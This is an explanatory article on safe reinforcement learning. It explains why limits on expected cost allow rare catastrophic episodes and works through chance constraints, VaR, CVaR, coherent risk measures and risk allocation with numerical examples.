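# Limiting rare catastrophic outcomes in reinforcement learning: chance constraints, CVaR and every-step limits

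## What does a limit on expected cost leave open?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, such as how to steer a robot or adjust a drug dose. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm those decisions may do. Its standard methods limit the average harm over many runs, which can stay low even if a few runs end in disaster. Some researchers therefore set stricter limits on the probability of a bad run, the harm done in the worst runs, the harm in every run, or the harm at every moment of a run.

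### Agents, rewards and costs

At each time step, the decision-maker, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings (such as a robot's position and speed), picks an action (such as a motor command) and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better the task is going. The surroundings then move to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and it may be random, assigning a probability to each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

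A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures harm. Eitan Altman set out its theory in 1999. Write R for the total reward of one episode, C for its total cost and d for the budget. The problem is then

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E averages over everything random: the starting state, the policy's own choices and the way the surroundings respond. C varies from run to run. The same policy can incur a cost of 0 in one episode and 300 in the next.

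Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, gives these symbols concrete values. In its navigation tasks, a robot steers past hazards and incurs one unit of cost for each violation at each step. In its running tasks, the robot incurs one unit for each step above a speed limit. The experiments in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) use episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25 per episode.

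### Why expected cost became the standard

The main reason is convenience. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected cost of a policy depends only on how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, and not on which visits fall in the same episode. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, lay out the consequence. Let γ be a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward or cost the later it comes, and let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Then, up to a scaling constant,

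expected reward = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), and expected cost = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a).

Both are linear in x. The only other requirement, also linear in x, is that the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the problem is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The policy's probability of taking action a in a state is the share of visits to that state in which the agent takes a.

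Backward induction, the usual method for solving MDPs, starts at the last step and works back, choosing the best action in each state separately. Under a shared budget, these choices affect each other because cost incurred in one state leaves less of the budget for the others. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that Altman's linear program finds an optimal policy where backward induction cannot.

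Most practical problems have too many states for a linear program, or unknown transition probabilities, and here the expectation is convenient a second time. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so the two combine into a single reward r − λc, and any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a price on cost that training adjusts as it goes:

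λ ← max(0, λ + η (E[C] − d)),

with η a small step size. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls once it is below. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this affinity between cost and reward as a reason for the formulation's popularity. The method has a well-known practical fault, in that the price tends to overshoot and oscillate, but it is simple to add to existing code. Even papers whose whole aim is to control rare, expensive episodes, such as *BCPPO* (2026), still take the expected-cost CMDP as the standard framework.

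### Ninety harmless episodes and ten bad ones

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is 100.

The bad episodes could be much worse. Each of the ten could cost 250, ten times the budget, before the mean reached 25.

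Training with a multiplier does not correct this, because the multiplier's update depends on E[C] − d. A second policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode gives the same value as the first, 10 − 25 = −15, so the multiplier falls by the same amount for both, even though a tenth of the first policy's episodes run far over the limit. Tetteh and Fleming measured the same pattern of acceptable mean and high-cost tail in a trained policy.

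Theorems in this field need careful reading for the same reason. The safety theorem of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy chosen during training meets the limit. That probability is over the data the learner happens to collect. The limit itself is still E[C] ≤ d, and the paper states that single episodes may exceed d.

The mean is the right quantity to limit for some kinds of harm. If cost stands for fuel or wear on a part, and a high-cost episode is bad only in proportion to its cost, then only the total over thousands of episodes matters, and the mean determines it. The mean is not enough when one episode at cost 100 is worse than ten episodes at cost 10, although the total is the same.

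### Gambling within the budget

Suppose an agent's expected cost per episode must be at most 25, and it has two plans. One is harmless and earns a reward of 1. The other earns a reward of 2 but has a cost of 1,000, which represents a crash. If the agent picks the crash plan with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + p and its expected cost is 1,000p. The best policy under the limit therefore crashes in 2.5% of episodes.

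According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an optimal policy for a CMDP with one cost limit is in general a "split" policy. It takes a fixed action in every state but one, where it randomises between two actions so that the expected cost exactly meets the limit. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) argues that such policies can behave badly in practice, and gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. He argues for deterministic policies, which are predictable but much harder to compute.

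Banning random policies would not remove randomness from the environment, so a deterministic policy could still exceed the budget. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a small example with a budget of 0.5. One action always costs 0.5. Another costs 0.5 on average, sometimes nothing and sometimes more than the budget. If an episode must stop as soon as its cost exceeds the budget, the first action earns a reward of 0.5 and the second only 0.4 on average. A learner that limits expected cost still chooses the second action every time, because its average cost fits the budget and the learner doesn't account for the stop.

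### Safe starts that pay for dangerous ones

The expectation also averages over starting states, so low costs from easy starts can offset high costs from hard ones. If 95 starts in 100 lead to no cost and the other 5 lead to a cost of 400 each, the mean is 20 and the policy meets a budget of 25. Each of those 5 starts still leads to a cost sixteen times the budget, and the limit doesn't identify which starts they are.

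*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses emergency braking to show what a limit on average cost over all starting states can miss. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. No policy can avoid a collision with less room than that, but a good policy always avoids one with more. A limit on the average doesn't reproduce this boundary well, because it counts an avoidable collision the same as an unavoidable one. Ma and colleagues propose instead to keep expected cost within budget from every starting state where some policy can do so. If that is possible from every start, any policy that meets their limit also meets the ordinary one, but the reverse isn't true. They also note that limits on a percentile of cost have the same flaw if they pool all starts, since an allowance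 of 5% bad episodes could fall entirely on a few bad starts.

Language models show the same effect when developers limit the average harm over prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. One model in their experiments met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

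### Late disasters and the discount factor

Practical algorithms rarely work with the plain total C. They train a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the cost still to come from a given state and action. An ordinary cost critic learns the mean of that cost, usually with discounting, which multiplies a cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a cost at step 500 counts at about 0.7% of its size, so a disaster with a cost of 1,000 at that step adds less than 7 to the discounted total.

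The budget must also shrink to match the discounted scale. The simplest conversion assumes that costs arrive evenly over the episode. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted budget of about 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. Because discounting gives early costs more weight, a single cost of 3 at the first step breaks this limit, while a single cost of 380 at step 500 just about passes. Tetteh and Fleming observe that the usual implementations train on discounted costs but test on undiscounted ones, so a policy can satisfy the limit in training and fail it in testing. Wachi and colleagues write the formulation with a separate discount factor for cost, which lets a designer set it closer to 1. At 0.999, a cost at step 500 still counts about 61%, but the critic must predict much further ahead.

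### What the mean does guarantee

The mean does put some ceiling on rare disasters. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality holds for every policy:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

Because an episode's cost C is never negative, the mean cost is at least k · P(C ≥ k) for any positive k. With a mean of 25, the chance that an episode costs 100 or more is therefore at most 25%. The chance that it costs 1,000 or more is at most 2.5%, which is the rate the gambling agent reached. The mean alone gives no tighter general bound, because a policy that costs 100 in a quarter of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean of 25 and reaches the 25% limit.

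A designer could lower the budget on mean cost until the inequality gives a low enough bound on the probability of a high-cost episode. For example, keeping the mean at or below 1 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes cost 100 or more. But a budget strict enough for the worst distribution of costs is far too strict for a mild one. A budget of 1 would reject a policy that costs 2 in every episode and never comes near 100.

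The same trade appears when the harm is a visit to an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one unsafe visit in an episode is no greater than the expected number of unsafe visits, and some earlier work used this to replace a limit on the probability with a limit on the expected number. Meeting the second limit guarantees the first, but the bound can be very loose. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone once in 100 episodes, and stays there for 200 steps, averages 2 unsafe steps per episode. The bound on its failure probability is then 200%, while the true probability is 1%.

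Discounting weakens even this guarantee. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at step 500 counts only 0.0066, so if failure can come that late, bounding its probability means dividing the discounted mean by 0.0066. A discounted mean of 0.001 then guarantees only that the probability of failure is below about 15%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost limit can imply a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two are not equivalent.

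### Small updates and the remaining budget

Learning algorithms improve a policy in many small updates, each based on episodes that the previous policy generated. The further the new policy departs from the old one, the less reliably its cost can be estimated from those episodes. In *SCPO*, Mhamed and Gu (2023) derive a bound on this cost whose error term grows with the largest change in action probabilities and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. A trust region limits this error by capping how far the policy may change in one update. The best-known method of this type for CMDPs, constrained policy optimization (CPO), imposes both the cap and the cost limit at every update.

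Under a limit on discounted expected cost, Altman's theory guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to remember how much cost it has already incurred. Under a limit on the cost of each episode, it may need to. Mhamed and Gu describe a task with two states, ten steps and a budget of 5, in which the agent should stay in the costly state for five steps and then leave. The costly state looks the same at every step, so an agent that observes only the state cannot tell when to leave. It can always stay, always leave, or leave at random. If it leaves at random, it leaves too early in some episodes and exceeds the budget in others.

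The remedy is to add the cost so far, or equivalently the remaining budget, to the state. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) also adds the number of steps left, since the best way to use a remaining budget of 3 differs between two steps and two hundred. In the two-state task, the extra information allows a simple deterministic policy that incurs a cost of exactly 5 in every episode, but it increases the number of states from two to twenty by Mhamed and Gu's count.

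## How can the risk of a bad episode be put into one number?

The cost C of an episode has a distribution of possible values, but a limit requires a single number to compare with the budget d. A risk measure is a rule that turns such a distribution into one number, and expected cost is the simplest. Much of the theory comes from finance. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes a risk measure as the amount of money a bank must add to a position before a regulator accepts it. The same mathematics applies to episodes, with cost in place of financial loss.

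Three policies each have an expected cost of 10. The steady policy always costs 10. The one-in-ten policy costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the others. The one-in-a-hundred policy costs 1,000 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the others. All three satisfy a limit on expected cost with a budget of 25.

### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the smallest cost level that C exceeds with probability at most ε:

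VaR(C; ε) = min { η : P(C > η) ≤ ε }.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that VaR(C; ε) ≤ d is the same condition as P(C > d) ≤ ε, which engineers usually call a chance constraint.

The one-in-ten policy exceeds a cost of 0 in exactly 10% of episodes, so its value-at-risk (VaR) at ε = 0.1 is 0. It also meets a 10% chance constraint at budget 25. The one-in-a-hundred policy also has a VaR of 0. The steady policy has no bad episodes, but its VaR of 10 is the highest of the three.

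This happens because VaR depends on where the tail begins, not on how far it extends. If the bad episodes of the one-in-ten policy cost 100,000 instead of 100, its VaR at ε = 0.1 would still be 0.

A chance constraint can be looser than a limit on expected cost. Each of the gambling agent's crashes costs 1,000, so a limit of 25 on expected cost allows it to crash in at most 2.5% of episodes, while a 10% chance constraint allows up to 10%.

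### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst ε fraction of episodes. For the one-in-ten policy, CVaR is 100 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, half of the worst fifth of episodes cost 100 and half cost nothing, so CVaR is 50. At ε = 1, CVaR is the mean cost of all episodes, 10.

CVaR is the average cost of the worst ε fraction of episodes. Many texts describe it as the expected cost of an episode, given that the cost reaches VaR. The two are equal if C has a continuous distribution, but they can differ when C is a count of violations, as it often is in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a policy costs 100 in 4% of episodes and nothing otherwise. The worst 5% of episodes consist of the 4% that cost 100 and another 1% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 80. The VaR is 0, and the average cost is 4 over episodes that cost at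 least 0 and 100 over episodes that cost more than 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to such discrete cases, which they consider important because models built from scenarios and finite samples produce them. A learner that estimates CVaR from a batch of recorded episodes always has a discrete distribution in front of it. Föllmer and Weber use a definition that covers every case, the average of VaR over all tail fractions up to ε:

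CVaR(C; ε) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR(C; u) du.

In the 4% example, VaR is 100 for u below 0.04 and 0 from there to 0.05, which again gives 80.

CVaR depends only on the average cost in the tail, not on how costs are spread within it. The one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred policies both have a CVaR of 100 at ε = 0.1, although the second policy's worst episodes have ten times the cost.

### Variance, exponential risk and the worst case

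The variance of C is the average squared distance from its mean. Limiting the variance alone works poorly, since a policy with a cost of 100 in every episode has a variance of 0. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to the mean helps, but it can still rank a worse policy as safer. The one-in-ten policy has a standard deviation of 30, so its mean plus four standard deviations is 130. A policy with a cost of 100 in every episode scores only 100, although its cost is never lower. The next section uses the mean and variance to bound the probability of failure through Cantelli's inequality.

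The exponential measure, also called entropic risk, is

(1/β) log E[exp(βC)],

where the parameter β > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. Every episode counts, but expensive ones count exponentially more. For small β the measure is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, and as β grows it approaches the highest cost that can occur. According to Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, its use in Markov decision processes goes back to Howard and Matheson in 1972, and choosing the parameter is often difficult. The one-in-ten policy shows why. Its exponential risk is 24.7 at β = 0.02, just within the budget of 25, and 35.6 at β = 0.03. A designer can explain what it means to look at the worst tenth of episodes, but it is much harder to say why β should be 0.02.

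The worst case is the smallest cost level that C exceeds with probability zero. Limiting it to d gives an almost-sure constraint, which must hold in every episode that can occur. The worst case doesn't depend on how likely the worst episode is, so a cost of 100 once in a million episodes counts the same as a cost of 100 in every episode.

A spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. For example, a designer who cares about both the worst tenth and the worst hundredth of episodes can average the CVaRs at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. This average differs between the two policies that have the same CVaR at ε = 0.1.

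| Measure | Steady | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 30 | 99.5 |
| VaR at ε = 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at ε = 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential risk at β = 0.01 | 10 | 15.9 | 539.9 |
| Average of CVaR at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 550 |
| Worst case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

### Four axioms for a coherent measure

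With so many candidates, it helps to ask what any sensible measure should satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure with all four coherent. Written for a measure ρ of cost, they are:

- Monotonicity: if C₁ is never higher than C₂, then ρ(C₁) ≤ ρ(C₂).
- Translation: adding a fixed cost m to every episode adds m to the risk, so ρ(C + m) = ρ(C) + m.
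- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same factor k ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kC) = kρ(C).
- Subadditivity: combining two risks never scores worse than their sum, so ρ(C₁ + C₂) ≤ ρ(C₁) + ρ(C₂).

The mean plus four standard deviations breaks monotonicity, as the comparison with the policy that always costs 100 showed. VaR breaks subadditivity. Suppose a robot's route passes two independent hazards, each with a 4% chance of costing 100, and let ε = 0.05. The cost of either hazard alone exceeds 0 with a probability of only 4%, so its VaR is 0. The combined cost exceeds 0 with a probability of 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, and exceeds 100 with a probability of only 0.16%. Its VaR is therefore 100, which is more than the sum of the two separate VaRs.

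Each hazard has a CVaR of 80, as computed above. For the combined cost, the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 0.16% with a cost of 200 and another 4.84% with a cost of 100. The combined CVaR is their average, (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, which is well under 160, the sum of the two separate CVaRs.

The choice between CVaR and VaR matters when engineers check parts of a system separately. If they divide the risk budget among the parts and each part's CVaR stays within its share, the CVaR of the whole system stays within the budget. With VaR, the whole system can exceed the budget even when every part stays within its share.

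Föllmer and Weber question the axiom of positive homogeneity, under which an acceptable financial position remains acceptable at any multiple of its size. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures. These need not scale in proportion to the size of the risk, but a weighted average of two risks never scores worse than the same weighted average of their scores. Exponential risk belongs to this class and is not coherent. If every cost of the one-in-ten policy doubles, its exponential risk at β = 0.01 more than doubles, from 15.9 to 49.4. That may suit harms that get disproportionately worse with size. A drawback is that β depends on the unit of cost, so a designer who switches from metres to centimetres must divide β by 100 to keep the same limit.

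### A minimum over one extra number

Computing CVaR directly means finding the worst ε fraction of episodes, and that fraction changes whenever the policy changes. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoids the search:

CVaR(C; ε) = min over η of F(η), with F(η) = η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε.

Here (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which an episode exceeds the level η.

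The first step in seeing why the formula holds is to find the η that minimises F. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the excess by that amount in every episode that costs more than η. The slope of F is therefore 1 − P(C > η)/ε. It is negative as long as more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than η, and zero or positive after that, so F reaches its minimum at η = VaR.

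F equals CVaR when η is VaR. Every episode in the worst ε fraction has a cost of at least VaR, so the average cost of these episodes is VaR plus their average excess over VaR. The other episodes have no excess, so dividing the expected excess over all episodes by ε, as F does, gives the average excess within the worst fraction.

For the one-in-ten policy with ε = 0.1 and η between 0 and 100, the expected excess is 0.1 × (100 − η). Dividing by 0.1 and adding η gives F(η) = 100 for every η in this range, because the share of bad episodes equals ε. With ε = 0.05, F(η) is 200 − η, and its minimum is 100 at η = 100. With ε = 0.2, F(η) is 50 + η/2, and its minimum is 50 at η = 0. All three results match the direct averages.

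For a fixed η, computing F(η) takes only an ordinary expectation. Chow and colleagues show that a designer can solve the original problem by searching for the policy and η together. F(η) is at least as high as the true CVaR for every η, so a policy that satisfies F(η) ≤ d for some η also satisfies the CVaR limit.

Replacing (·)⁺/ε with other functions produces a family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents, or OCEs. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write the version for losses as

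min over η of { η + E[g(C − η)] }.

η can be read as a fixed amount that replaces part of the uncertain cost, and g as the penalty on what remains. Under CVaR, each unit of cost above η counts 1/ε times, which is 10 times when ε = 0.1, and a cost below η earns no credit. Choosing g(t) = (exp(βt) − 1)/β gives exponential risk. Choosing g(t) = t + βt²/2 gives the mean plus β/2 times the variance, provided that no episode's cost is more than 1/β below the mean. As t falls below −1/β, this g rises again, which an OCE doesn't allow. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the OCE family to cover CVaR, exponential risk and mean-variance in one analysis.

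The same risk measure can be applied to different random quantities. Lee and colleagues apply OCEs to single-step rewards pooled over time and episodes, rather than to episode totals, so ten bad steps in one episode count the same as one bad step in each of ten episodes, apart from discounting. The definitions in this section apply once, to the total C, while other methods reapply a risk measure at every step.

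### Worst expected cost under altered probabilities

CVaR also has a second reading, which mathematicians call its dual representation. Imagine an opponent who may change the probabilities of episodes, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/ε. CVaR is the highest expected cost the opponent can achieve:

CVaR(C; ε) = max E_Q[C], over all distributions Q that make no event more than 1/ε times as likely.

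For the one-in-ten policy at ε = 0.1, the opponent can multiply the 10% chance of a bad episode by 10, so a bad episode becomes certain and the expected cost is 100. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 5, so the chance of a bad episode becomes 50% and the expected cost is 50. For one of the robot's hazards at ε = 0.05, the factor is 20, which raises the chance of a strike from 4% to 80% and makes the expected cost 80. When both hazards are present, the opponent raises the chance of a double strike from 0.16% to 3.2% and makes a single strike happen in the remaining 96.8% of episodes, so the expected cost is 103.2.

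This reading explains why CVaR is subadditive. If the opponent can choose the worst distribution Q for each of two risks separately, it can do at least as much damage in total as when it must choose one Q for both. Föllmer and Weber describe a similar form for all coherent measures, which differ in the distributions they let the opponent choose. The mean allows no change. Exponential risk allows any change that keeps impossible events impossible, but subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between Q and the original probabilities.

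The dual reading also applies to errors in a simulator. Suppose a policy meets a CVaR limit of 25 at ε = 0.1 in simulation. Its expected cost in the real world is then at most 25 if no set of episodes is more than ten times as likely there as in the simulator. This condition is demanding for long episodes. An error that makes each of 1,000 steps in a bad sequence 1% more likely makes the whole sequence about 21,000 times as likely. The guarantee also doesn't cover a type of failure that the simulator never produces, because its probability in simulation is zero and ten times zero is still zero.

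### Which limits imply which

CVaR is an average of cost levels that are all at least as high as VaR, so it cannot be lower than VaR. A policy with CVaR ≤ d therefore meets the chance constraint at the same ε and d. It also meets the limit on expected cost, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least as high as the average cost of all episodes. A policy can meet both of these limits and still have a CVaR above d. At budget 25, the one-in-ten policy meets the limit on expected cost and the 10% chance constraint, but its CVaR is four times the budget.

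For this reason, Tangri and Calliess describe a CVaR limit as a "safe approximation" of a chance constraint. The CVaR limit is stricter, so it rejects some policies that the chance constraint accepts. For example, a policy with a cost of 300 in 1% of episodes and zero otherwise exceeds the budget a tenth as often as a 10% chance constraint allows. Its CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 30, so a CVaR limit of 25 rejects it. Föllmer and Weber report that CVaR is the smallest convex measure that depends only on the distribution of cost and never falls below VaR. Any other convex substitute of this kind is therefore at least as strict.

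A CVaR limit also lowers the ceiling that Markov's inequality puts on rare disasters. When costs are never negative, CVaR ≤ d implies

P(C ≥ k) ≤ εd/k for every k > d.

If episodes costing k or more were more frequent than this bound allows, they would raise the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes above d. With d = 25 and ε = 0.1, at most 2.5% of episodes can cost 100 or more, compared with 25% under a limit on the mean. The agent that gambles on the crash plan can now crash in at most 0.25% of episodes. Large overruns are still possible, since a policy that costs 250 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of exactly 25.

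### When failure is a yes-or-no event

Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. Suppose C is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it doesn't, and the probability of a collision is p. For p up to ε, CVaR is p/ε, so a CVaR limit of 0.5 at ε = 0.1 means that p must be at most 5%. Limiting p directly is simpler, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether C should be 100 or 1,000 for a collision, a choice that changes CVaR tenfold.

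Chance constraints also have an advantage when a policy is random. If an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between two policies that meet a chance constraint, its failure probability is the average of theirs, so it meets the constraint too. This can fail for CVaR limits. At ε = 0.1, a policy with a cost of 100 in every episode has a CVaR of 100, and so does a policy with a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has a cost of 200 in 2.5% of episodes and 100 in another 50%. The average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is 125, so it breaks a CVaR limit of 100 that both policies meet.

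VaR estimates are also easier to check against data than CVaR estimates. A VaR estimate can be scored with a penalty of 1 − ε for each unit by which the observed cost exceeds it, and ε for each unit by which the cost falls short. Over many episodes, the average penalty is lowest when the estimate equals VaR. Föllmer and Weber explain that no such score exists for CVaR alone, though they cite researchers who doubt that this matters much for testing forecasts.

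They also note that VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense that small changes in the distribution of the data barely change its estimates, while CVaR is sensitive to the tail by design. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes of the one-in-ten policy are bad, and a faulty sensor records the cost of one bad episode as 10,000 instead of 100. The CVaR estimate at ε = 0.1 rises from 100 to 199, while the VaR estimate stays at 0. But VaR is this stable only when costs have no gap near the chosen tail fraction, and the one-in-ten policy has a large gap there. If 101 episodes are bad instead of 100, the VaR estimate jumps from 0 to 100, while the CVaR estimate stays at 100.

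## How can the probability of failure be limited directly?

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure over a whole episode. The failure may be a total cost above the budget or a single event, such as a collision. Most learning algorithms, however, need quantities that add up step by step.

### Failure per step and failure per episode

If an agent fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the probability of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that probability to 1% would require a per-step failure probability of about 0.00001, a hundred times lower.

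If the steps are not independent, the average failure rate per step is an even poorer guide to how many episodes fail. Suppose two robots both fail at 0.1% of all steps, an average of one failed step per 1,000-step episode. The first robot fails at exactly one step in every episode, so all its episodes fail. The second gets stuck at the start of one episode in 1,000 and fails at every step of that episode, so only 0.1% of its episodes fail.

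Whatever the dependence between steps, the failure probability of an episode is still at most the expected number of failed steps. If pₜ is the probability of failure at step t, then

P(failure at some step) ≤ Σ pₜ.

This is the union bound.

### Dividing the allowed risk among the steps

A planner can keep an episode's failure probability within ε by giving each step a share of ε and keeping that step's failure probability pₜ within its share. This is called risk allocation. With ε = 10% and 1,000 equal shares, each step may fail with probability 0.0001. If the steps are independent and use their full shares, the true failure probability is 9.5%, so the 10% bound is only slightly conservative.

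Equal shares can waste reward, however. Suppose a rover must pass two narrow gaps, and its total failure probability may be at most 2%. Driving slowly is safe. Driving fast adds a 1.5% risk of a crash at each gap. It gains 10 units of reward at the first gap but only 1 unit at the second. With equal shares of 1%, the rover must drive slowly through both gaps. With shares of 1.5% for the first gap and 0.5% for the second, it can drive fast through the first and gain 10 units.

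A planner can find good shares itself, because Σ pₜ, the expected number of failed steps, is an ordinary expected cost. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the planner takes a risk wherever the extra reward per unit of failure probability exceeds λ. Driving fast earns 10/0.015 ≈ 667 per unit at the first gap and 67 at the second, so with any λ between these values the planner drives fast only at the first gap, which is the better plan. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015) developed a method of this type for robotic space exploration. It requires a known model of how the environment responds. Ayton and Williams note in *Vulcan* (2018) that dynamic programming with multipliers had solved chance-constrained problems with up to millions of states.

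The union bound is overly conservative for the robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone for 200 steps. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of failed steps would allow it to get stuck in only one episode out of 20,000, while a 1% limit on failed episodes would allow one in 100.

### When failure ends the episode

If the first failure ends the episode, no episode has more than one failed step. The union bound then becomes an equality, because failing at step 1, failing at step 2 and so on are separate cases that cannot occur together. A designer can therefore set a cost of 1 for entering a failure state and 0 for everything else. C is then 1 in a failed episode and 0 in any other, so

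E[C] = P(failure),

and the chance constraint is an ordinary limit on expected cost with a budget of ε. The linear program and the multiplier from constrained MDPs apply without any approximation. The method also works if the episode continues after a failure, as long as the state records whether a failure has already occurred and only the first one incurs the cost.

Ayton and Williams use this reformulation for missions that a collision would end, such as collecting samples in the oceans of Europa with an underwater vehicle. They also let the allowed failure probability depend on the expected reward, since mission designers accept more risk for a mission that is likely to yield much more. The allowed probability can rise with expected reward, but only at a decreasing rate.

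Very large problems remain difficult because all possible futures share one risk limit. If the vehicle takes a 1% risk after one outcome of its first sample, less risk is left for the other outcomes, so a planner that searches the tree of possible futures can't choose a plan for one branch without knowing its plans for the others. Ayton and Williams replace the shared limit with a separate condition on each sequence of safe states and actions. If every sequence that a policy can produce meets the condition, the policy satisfies the overall limit. The condition also rules out some policies that satisfy the limit, which reduced reward by a few percent on average in problems small enough to solve exactly. Their planner ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that go through all the states, and found a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes.

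### Why accumulated cost is different

Going over a budget is also a yes-or-no event, so its probability can be limited to ε by setting a cost of 1 if C exceeds d and limiting the expected value of that cost to ε. However, the current state and action alone don't determine whether the agent goes over budget, because that also depends on the cost it has already incurred. With a budget of 25, one more unit of cost is harmless if the agent has incurred 3 so far, but a failure if it has incurred 25.

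Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this in principle, because failure then occurs at the step where the remaining budget falls below zero. In training, however, an episode with a cost of 24 gets the same signal as one with a cost of 0, so the learner gets no warning as it approaches the limit. Failures are also rare. A policy that fails with exactly the allowed probability, ε = 0.02, averages only two failures in a batch of 100 episodes. Tangri and Calliess describe this sparse signal as a main weakness of methods that use the yes-or-no cost.

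### A table of failure probabilities

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, calculate the probability of exceeding the budget by working back from the last step. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the agent goes over budget by the end, given that it is in state s at step h with a remaining budget of b. If the policy takes action a there, with cost c(s, a), then

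q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1),

where the sum is over all possible next states s′. After the last step, q is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 if it is not. Lu and Yi prove that the state, the remaining budget and the time are enough for this calculation, so the rest of the history doesn't matter.

For example, suppose a motor runs for three steps and is either cool or hot at each one. A hot step costs 1, a cool step costs nothing, and the budget is 1, so two hot steps are a failure. A cool motor becomes hot at the next step with probability 0.1, and a hot motor stays hot with probability 0.5. The probabilities of failure are:

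| | Cool, 1 left | Cool, 0 left | Hot, 1 left | Hot, 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 1 |

A motor that is hot at step 2 with 1 unit left uses up its budget at that step. It then fails if it is still hot at step 3, which happens with probability 0.5. A motor that is cool at step 1 with 1 unit left becomes hot at step 2 with probability 0.1, so its failure probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A 10% chance constraint therefore accepts this policy if the motor starts cool and rejects it if the motor starts hot.

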